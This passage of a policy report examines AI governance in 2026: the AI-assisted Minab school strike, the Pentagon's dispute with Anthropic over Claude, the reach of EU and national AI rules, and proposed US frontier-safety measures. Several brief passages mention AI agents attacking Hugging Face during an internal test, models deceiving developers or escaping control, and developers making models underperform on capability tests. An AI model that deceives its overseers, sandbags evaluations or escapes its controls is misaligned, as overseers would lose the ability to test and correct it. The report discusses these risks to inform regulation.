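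An army at peace, by contrast, loses nothing from a six-month test unless a war begins during it. The argument against restraint therefore applies much more strongly to a ban on autonomous weapons, which would permanently give up the 36 extra successes, than to a rule requiring peacetime testing. People debating military AI often treat a ban and a testing rule as if they were the same.

### The school in Minab

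On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. At least 123 children died. Counts of the total dead range from 150 to 175, with a UN mission counting 157. The mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

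American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and suggests targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

The fullest account of the error comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, too much reliance on AI, and staffing cuts at the office responsible for protecting civilians, according to summaries by Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

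Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, but he was not reporting an inquiry's findings. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

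The Pentagon could settle much of this but has not. It began an investigation in March. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Newsweek found them still unpublished on 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review.

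Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true. If a record wrongly lists a school as a military site, a program that uses it can still recommend the school as a target while working exactly as designed. Testing the software alone might not have caught this error. A rule requiring a recent image and a check by a named person before anyone approves a fixed target would have had a better chance of catching it.

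Such a rule might not have slowed the campaign much. If each check took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 analysts each working one eight-hour shift. Because the school was a fixed site, analysts could have checked it before the war began, unless planners added it to the list at the last moment. Some targets might not have had recent images, and commanders would then have had to choose between delaying those strikes and accepting the risk.

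The missing international rules probably made little difference to this strike. The Geneva talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight, so a treaty from those talks would not have covered the strike if a person approved it. The A Coruña declaration is more relevant, but it is voluntary and the United States did not sign it. The law of armed conflict already required American commanders to verify their targets, but they seem to have lacked the staff and procedures to do so, some of which the Pentagon had cut.

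The error at Minab suggests how a security gap could arise. An enemy that knew the Americans were relying on old images could move a headquarters and let them waste missiles on the empty building. No enemy is known to have caused the Minab error or gained militarily from it, so it is not itself an example of a security gap in the sense used here.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

No US statute specifies whether the armed forces may let a general-purpose AI model choose whom to kill. In 2026 the government and one of its suppliers fought over that use through contract terms, procurement law and the courts.

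The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar wording.

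Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. Even before the dispute, the limits were a weak safeguard. They were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

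On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the country and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

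Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court that Hegseth had used two laws, and the company had to challenge them in two places.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Blocked the first designation for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to pause the second designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled the first designation illegal |
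| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

The government argues that a supplier with control over its model is itself a security risk. An army cannot fully inspect a large model, and it depends on the company for each new version. If the company disagrees with how the army fights, the army must trust that the company will not change the model to suit its own views. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

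The California court found little to support this worry in Anthropic's case, though the worry is reasonable in general. The government conceded that Anthropic had no back door into models already in use, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, which it based on the company's public criticism. The court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

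The appeals court in Washington was much more deferential. In April it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, MeriTalk reports. At a May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. It held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

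Judge Rao's point applies to every large model, including those from suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. If the danger is that a model may behave unpredictably, removing one company's product does little to reduce it. Requiring tests of every supplier's models, and of each new version before use, would address it more directly.

The dispute also hurt the military. Hegseth himself had credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon then ordered it out of its systems in the first week of a war. Congress might have prevented this by passing a law limiting autonomous weapons and surveillance before the contract talks. Anthropic would then have had less reason to write its own limits, though it could still have refused to sell Claude for uses the law allowed.

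On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse expects the court to agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The judges are deciding only how the government may treat a supplier. Until Congress decides otherwise, the Pentagon's own directive and its contracts will determine whether the armed forces may use AI for autonomous killing.

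## What gives a government the power to set its own AI rules

The Pentagon could threaten to stop buying from Anthropic, but it could not make the company accept its terms. Whether companies follow a government's rules depends largely on what they would lose by refusing.

A *rule-setter* is a government whose rules change what AI companies do even if no other government adopts them. A *rule-follower* gets only the protection that other governments' rules happen to give it. Six things can make a government a rule-setter: a large market, developers or data centres on its territory, government purchasing, control of a scarce input, staff who can test models, and courts that can award damages.

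### A market too large to leave

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A company that sells in the EU must follow EU rules there, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford set out five conditions that must all hold for this to happen.

1. The market is so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
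2. The government has the expertise and institutions to write and enforce rules.
3. It wants strict rules. A lenient rule changes nothing abroad, because companies already meet it.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go elsewhere.
5. Companies prefer to offer one version of the product everywhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more, which they thought could well be enough. They treated the fifth condition as a comparison of profits outside the EU. A company will sell its EU version everywhere if

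*R*ₑ − *V*ₑ > *R*ₙ − *V*ₙ − *F* − *D*.

*R* is revenue outside the EU and *V* is the compliance cost that rises with sales. The small *e* marks the EU version and the small *n* marks a separate non-EU version. *F* is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with the separate version, and *D* is the cost of maintaining two versions.

Suppose a company sells hiring software. Outside the EU, it would earn $100 million a year from a separate version or $98 million from the EU version, which is slightly slower. The EU version also costs $3 million a year in compliance, which leaves $95 million. If *F* is $0.5 million, *V*ₙ is zero and maintaining a second version (*D*) costs $6 million, the separate version leaves only $93.5 million, so the company sells the EU version everywhere. But if the versions differ only in an on-screen notice, *D* might be $0.1 million. The separate version then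 leaves $99.4 million, so the company sells the EU version only in the EU.

Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the strongest effect where compliance changes a product early in its development, as it may with medical devices and some software for managing workers. They expected little effect from chatbot notices, which a company can show only to Europeans, or from rules on credit scoring, which is mostly a regional business.

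Their main forecast is still untested because the EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems. Its duties on general-purpose models do apply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice for them. But the companies had published safety plans before the code existed, so it is hard to tell how much of what they now do worldwide is due to the EU.

Companies that have threatened to leave over AI rules have mostly stayed so far. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat that Abiri cites, but OpenAI did not leave.

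### Products withheld from Europe

A company can also stay in the EU but keep some of its products out. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11 percent of the releases came out later than in the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent in Britain.

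The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data-protection law, which makes it risky to train models on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Europeans lost fairly little access to AI models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time, and the EU waited for one only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. In the EU, Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases, the highest share of the four companies. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots reached the EU 18 months after they reached the United States. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies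 kept a publicly released model from Britain or the EU.

In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple announced that it would not offer its new assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, and says regulators rejected every safe way of giving rival assistants access to its devices. According to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026), the Commission replied that Apple had simply asked for a blanket exemption, which the law does not allow. Apple still planned to offer the assistant to Europeans on Macs, where it does not face the same duties. The law therefore probably led to the decision, whichever side was being unreasonable.

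Siegmann and Anderljung had warned that this law might affect large companies' AI products in Europe more than the AI Act would. They also doubted that the law would spread abroad, since companies can offer a different version in each market. Apple did this, and the EU's market was large enough to make it change its plans for Europe but not elsewhere.

### Territory, purchasing and scarce inputs

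A government has the most direct power over companies on its own territory. It can inspect their offices, question their staff and regulate work that never reaches a customer. California can do this to OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. Most other governments can regulate only what these companies sell to their citizens. The EU may be an exception. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may apply even to models that a company never releases publicly.

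Data centres give a government less control. The government can inspect a data centre or cut off its power, but the operator can copy a model to another country within hours. This control matters more when chips are scarce, because the operator cannot replace the hardware as quickly.

A government can set rules for AI through its purchasing contracts, which does not always require a new law. A national health service could require all its AI suppliers to pass a security test. The law firm King & Spalding notes that an EU report recommends using procurement to strengthen European suppliers and "digital sovereignty". But contract terms bind only companies that want the contract, and a small country's orders may be worth less to a company than the cost of meeting the terms.

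A small country can be powerful if it controls a scarce input. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has never delivered one to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure. The machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government its own influence over their sale.

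### Testers and courts

A government also needs people who can tell whether a company has complied. New York has created an office to enforce its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, but the office appointed its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026). A new state research center will help the office review companies' safety plans and test their models. The center has $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the state hopes to involve more than 80 researchers.

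Courts can make a company pay for harm even where no legislature has written an AI rule. CyberScoop reports that Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, expects American liability for AI failures to develop mainly through lawsuits. Stewart Gloster considers this a poor method because a ruling fits the facts of one case and may suit the next one badly.

A liability law is also of little use if nobody sues. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, yet Siegmann and Anderljung note that it led to little litigation in the EU itself. A revised directive, which explicitly covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It should make it easier for people injured by an AI system to win compensation.

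### Foreign pressure and dependence

A government may have the power to enforce a rule and still decide against it because the consequences would be too serious. According to Abiri, the Trump administration has pressed allies to deregulate AI and threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements.

The United States has also used trade threats against the EU's other technology laws. In July 2026, members of Congress asked Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). The Commission then fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (Ingham, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, 2026). On 24 July, Trump announced an investigation that could lead to tariffs (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade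 practices*, 2026). He has also threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

None of these threats was about the AI Act, but they make the Act riskier to enforce. Suppose the Commission wants to fine an American AI company and sees a 10 percent chance that Washington will respond with tariffs that cost European exporters €10 billion. The expected loss is €1 billion, so the fine would have to prevent about that much harm to be worthwhile. The EU already seems to be adjusting its tax plans. Yicai reported in October that the EU was considering a tax on all large companies to avoid singling out American technology firms.

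Dependence on foreign models also weakens a regulator because another government can cut off access. The American order of June 2026 cut off every foreigner from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The EU had to negotiate with the White House to get access back (The Next Web, 2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes alarm among politicians around the world about their dependence on American AI.

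The EU can order a dangerous American model off its market, but the order would also take the model away from European hospitals and businesses. The threat of such an order is more believable if those users have a good alternative. Foreign cloud services create a similar problem, since a government will hesitate to punish a company that stores its tax records.

### Market power without finished standards

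The EU has a large market and strong legal powers. It can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But for high-risk systems it relies on private standards bodies to define much of what the law requires, and most of their standards are late.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies will fill the gap. A company has to certify that its system is accurate enough and that people can oversee it, but it decides what "enough" means. If the system later harms someone, courts and regulators will probably start from the company's own documents, so the company will in effect have written the rule.

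Suppose a vendor sells software that screens a million benefit claims for fraud, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. The software classifies 99 percent of both honest and fraudulent claims correctly. It flags 9,900 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones, so half of the resulting accusations are wrong. Without a standard, the vendor can report 99 percent accuracy without disclosing how many accusations are wrong. A Dutch tax agency that used a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and no published standard specified how many errors were too many.

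More money for the standards bodies would help, but Just Security points out that companies take part in the drafting and have reason to keep standards loose. Leaving the details for later can also keep a bill from becoming law. Canada's 2022 AI bill left its main terms for officials to define after it passed. Businesses, unions and academics complained that they could not judge rules that did not exist yet, and the bill died in 2025.

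### Governments that acted alone

Just Security proposes testing an AI rule by whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The laws below do poorly on this test, though some have other strengths.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
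| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same, plus registration; report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Label AI content; manage the risks of AI in sensitive areas | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Fully since 1 September 2025 | Cooperate with the government | None |
| Brazil, data-protection law | September 2020 | Have a legal basis for using personal data, including to train AI | 2 percent of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais |

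California passed the first American law that makes frontier developers publish a safety plan and follow it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The computing threshold comes from President Biden's revoked executive order, and New York and South Korea adopted the same number. The EU's threshold for the most advanced models is one-tenth as high.

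SB 53 also draws on companies' own practices. The largest AI companies already published safety plans, and so far the law has mainly turned those promises into legal duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that this is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

**New York** copied California's thresholds but added registration and a permanent office to oversee it. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not learn what companies tell the office. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

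The bill that New York's legislature passed was much tougher than the final law. It would have banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to California's law before signing it.

The law has changed companies' public positions more than their conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year, then supported it a month after Hochul signed it, according to 張. At a city council hearing in October, their representatives would not promise to withhold any model that had not passed independent safety tests.

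New York's fines give companies little reason to comply. A $3 million fine is 0.006 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, or 500 times as much.

South Korea followed the EU in putting heavier duties on AI in sensitive areas such as health care and lending. Its main innovation was to put these duties in the same law as support for the AI industry, including data centres. Large foreign companies must also name a representative in the country whom the regulator can contact.

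The government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. When the law took effect, the science ministry said no model in the world yet met all the conditions for the law's frontier duties. So developers have had little reason to change their models.

**Japan** copied much less from the EU. Its law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but not punish them. The government relies instead on existing laws and on companies' concern for their reputation. In January 2026 it asked Elon Musk's company X to stop the chatbot Grok from making sexual images of real people, and X restricted the feature that month. Several other countries were threatening to ban Grok at the time, so Japan's request was probably only a small part of the reason.

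**Brazil**, a middle-income country, got a faster result from a data-protection law that it had largely copied from the EU. The law does not mention generative AI, but in July 2024 the regulator used it to order Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. Meta complied and suspended its generative AI tools in the country. The regulator lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to opt out.

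Brazil has more than 200 million people, so Meta had good reason to settle. A smaller country might have lost the tools. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that countries often copy EU rules without considering local conditions or giving the people affected a say. ITIF receives money from technology companies, but the objection is fair when a country copies a whole law and lacks the staff to enforce it. Brazil had a regulator that could act, and the regulator used the law on a problem that affected Brazilians.

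### Joint action by middle-sized countries

Countries too small to influence AI companies on their own can gain influence by adopting the same rules. Suppose a company would earn $20 million a year in each of three countries, and meeting one country's rules costs $30 million a year. If the rules differ, the company leaves all three countries. If they are identical, spending $30 million a year lets it earn $60 million across the three, so it stays and complies.

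The EU is the most successful example, with one law covering 27 countries. A similar group of Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Brazil could be nearly as large. Together they produce about 14 percent of the world's output at market exchange rates, compared with about 18 percent for the EU.

So far, cooperation beyond the EU has been voluntary. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, under Japan's leadership. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, whose members have tested models together. Joint testing particularly helps countries that cannot afford a full team of testers, but the network cannot order a company to do anything.

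A coalition would also have to withstand American pressure on its members. In November 2026 the United States proposed separate tariffs on 14 economies over alleged industrial overcapacity, ranging from 15 percent for the EU to as much as 35 percent for Vietnam, according to 冯 (2026), in *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒，欧盟高官驳斥“荒谬”，亚洲贸易伙伴纷纷反驳回击*. The dispute shows how Washington could offer one coalition member a better deal for dropping a rule, though it is not about AI. Members would be harder to split if they agreed in advance to respond together.

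### The cost of a patchwork

Companies object that complying with each government's separate rules is costly. 張 notes that AI developers already must track different duties in dozens of American states. Suppose 20 governments each require a separate report that costs $200,000 a year to prepare. The total of $4 million would be 0.8 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 80 percent for a start-up that earns $5 million.

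The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem because they reserve their heaviest duties for large companies. Small developers of frontier models still have to report incidents, but there can't be many such developers, because training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. The training takes roughly 70 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, at $2 an hour, if the chip runs at 40 percent of its rated speed.

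Rules that differ only in strictness are also fairly easy to follow together. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. New York and Illinois, whose law starts in 2027, share California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a company can send all three states much the same report. California's SB 53 also allows the state to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule instead of its own.

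Conflicting rules are a bigger problem. If one government requires companies to keep conversation records for inspection and another requires them to delete those records, no single version of a product can comply with both. The objection is also stronger for narrower laws, such as those on hiring software or deepfakes, which often apply to small companies.

Copying another government's wording reduces these costs, but it also copies any mistakes in that wording. New York and Illinois, for example, copied California's definition of an incident, which is too narrow.

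## Safety rules that need not wait for other countries

A government can adopt some safety rules without copying another country's law or waiting for a treaty. A rule is worth adopting alone if it makes the country safer even when no other country follows, and if it delays the country's own developers only slightly. The American proposals of 2026 show how six such measures could work and what can go wrong with them.

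### Incident reports

An incident law needs a definition of what companies must report, a deadline, and an office that reads the reports and can act on them. The definition has caused the most trouble, because California's did not clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has a broader definition. It counts unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control over a model as incidents even if nobody is harmed, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company that discovered a foreign agency had copied its weights would have to tell the Commerce Department.

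FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the sponsors' June draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer. The July bill includes them, but only if the deception happens outside a designed test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's law has the same weakness.

Reporting incidents is cheap for a company that spends billions on research. If it has 80 incidents to report and each report takes 40 hours of work at $150 an hour, the total is $480,000. The reports help close the security gap because the government can warn the owner of a vulnerable system before an attacker finds the same flaw.

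A government can enforce a duty to report accidents on any company it can fine, without cooperation from other countries. The reports would not cover accidents at foreign laboratories that do no business in the country. Because OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare breach, a good law would also require developers to monitor their AI agents and keep the logs.

### Secure storage of model weights

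A storage rule would specify what kind of attacker a company must be able to keep out and by when, and would let inspectors hire hackers to check. A law could take its wording from RAND's five existing security levels, requiring protection against crime syndicates (SL3) immediately and against routine operations by leading state agencies (SL4) two years later.

This measure depends least on other countries because it protects something inside the developer's own buildings. It helps with both gaps, at least until an equally capable model is free to download.

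The main drawback is slower research. Suppose a country has a three-month lead, a theft would wipe it out, and the rule cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 5 percent. The rule then saves an average of 0.15 months of lead a year (5 percent of three months). If isolation slows development by 1 percent, the country loses 0.12 months a year, so the rule slightly helps it stay ahead. At a 2 percent slowdown, the rule shrinks the lead on average, and the government would have to justify it by the security benefit. With a seven-month lead, the break-even slowdown is about 3 percent. These figures slightly overstate the rule's benefit, because a thief gets one model but not the ability to build the next.

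The July FRONTIER Act would make large developers describe in a published plan how they secure their model weights. It would give a new official at the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for such plans, so the rule's strength would depend on those requirements.

A storage rule does not address distillation. A bipartisan bill described by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) would let AI companies share information about distillation attacks and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behavior. That could help against copiers who meet resistance at one company and move to another.

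### Independent testing before release

In a pre-release test, the developer gives the finished model to outside testers. Ideally, they also get a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, since an attacker may remove the refusals. The testers try to make the model hack, help with weapons or escape its controls. The developer then fixes the problems they find or delays the release.

Testing puts a company at a competitive disadvantage mostly by delaying its release, and a fixed deadline limits that delay. If the testers have 30 days and don't finish in time, the company could release the model unless the government formally objects.

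Safety checks at release may come too late for some dangers, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test. The Brennan Center's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Testing models before internal use would do this, but it could delay research as well as sales, so it needs to be quicker or limited to the riskiest models.

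Testing also requires methods that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, warns that the blueprint's main requirements, including risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. It says the blueprint presents as a list duties that form a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". Incident reports and secure storage have fewer prerequisites, which is a reason to start with them.

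A country can find flaws in the models its own companies release by testing them, even if rivals do nothing. Government testers can also examine foreign open-weight models without permission, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. They can then tell hospitals and power companies what such a model can do, though they cannot stop people from downloading it.

### The power to stop a dangerous model

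The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

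Compared with the improvised shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the bill's procedure would give a company reasons it could challenge and an end date for the order. It would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

The fine for disobeying is up to $10 million per violation per day. A company earning $30 million a day from the suspended model could pay that and still profit, so the bill also makes willful violations a crime.

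A power to stop a model costs almost nothing while it goes unused, but a false alarm can be expensive. A 45-day suspension of a model that earns $30 million a day would lose the company $1.35 billion in sales. If the order also covered development, the company would fall a month and a half behind its rivals too. The power closes a security gap only for models that somebody still controls. An order can keep a foreign service out of the country, but it comes too late once a model's weights have been published.

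### Duties triggered by measured capability

The usual threshold in frontier laws, 10²⁶ training operations, is easy to check, but the capability of a model trained with that much computation changes over time. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching today's 10²⁶ model would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Both models would fall below the threshold, even though they would be as dangerous as today's.

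According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Officials could exempt more developers as computing gets cheaper, but could not extend the law to smaller models that are just as dangerous.

The bill's higher tiers depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. An annual audit is compulsory only for a developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must undergo continuous outside assessment. A laboratory could therefore spend $12 billion from investors but earn only $10 million a year because it had not released a product. It would owe incident reports, and transparency reports when it deployed a model, but no audit, however capable its internal model was.

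A capability trigger avoids both problems. The government chooses private tests, for example of whether a model can break into a realistic company network without help. Any model that passes triggers stricter duties, such as SL4 storage and early access for defenders, whatever it cost to train. But developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, so testers would need the right to retrain a model to bring out its full ability. The rules could require testing only for models above a low computation threshold.

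The rules would do little to make most developers less competitive, because the duties apply only to developers with dangerous models. The same trigger can also set duties for people who defend systems. When testers find that a downloadable model passes the hacking test, power companies could be required to install critical repairs within 14 days instead of 60. That would close part of the security gap even if every rival published its models' weights.

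A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. The bill would give the government information without imposing limits, so it would place very little burden on American developers.

### Review and expiry dates

A review date requires officials to reconsider a rule, while an expiry date ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. Expiry dates suit provisions that could do lasting damage if they turn out badly. The June draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill, for example, would have ended its ban on state laws after three years, as Roll Call reported.

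Expiry is riskier for safeguards. If Congress is deadlocked when an incident-reporting law expires, the country will again have no such law. It would be safer to make the reporting duty permanent and let only the technical details expire, such as the list of tests or the computation threshold. Expiry dates don't close any gaps by themselves, but they limit the harm from a badly written rule. They take up a few officials' time, and they work whatever other countries do.

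### The American bills compared

By early December, Congress had several serious bills on frontier models. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Three other members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day and a draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act that week. Earlier and less publicly, Senate leaders had negotiated over a draft, and Anthropic had circulated a bill in Congress.

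| Proposal | Who tests | Who can order changes | When the government can block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for 45 days | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Independent verifiers | Commerce regulator, without binding safety standards | If the model is dangerous | Survive |
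| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Department and CAISI | If it seems unacceptably dangerous | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Commerce regulator, through licences | If it has no approval | Survive |
| Senate draft | Disputed | Not settled | If the government judges it unsafe | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Federal court | If Commerce persuades a court of an imminent risk | Overridden on frontier AI |

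The Senate draft is the hardest to judge. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court. As of September, the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

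A duty of care adapts well to new technology because it sets a goal instead of a method. For the same reason, it gives a company little guidance on what to do. It works best alongside specific duties, which give a court something to compare the company's conduct with.

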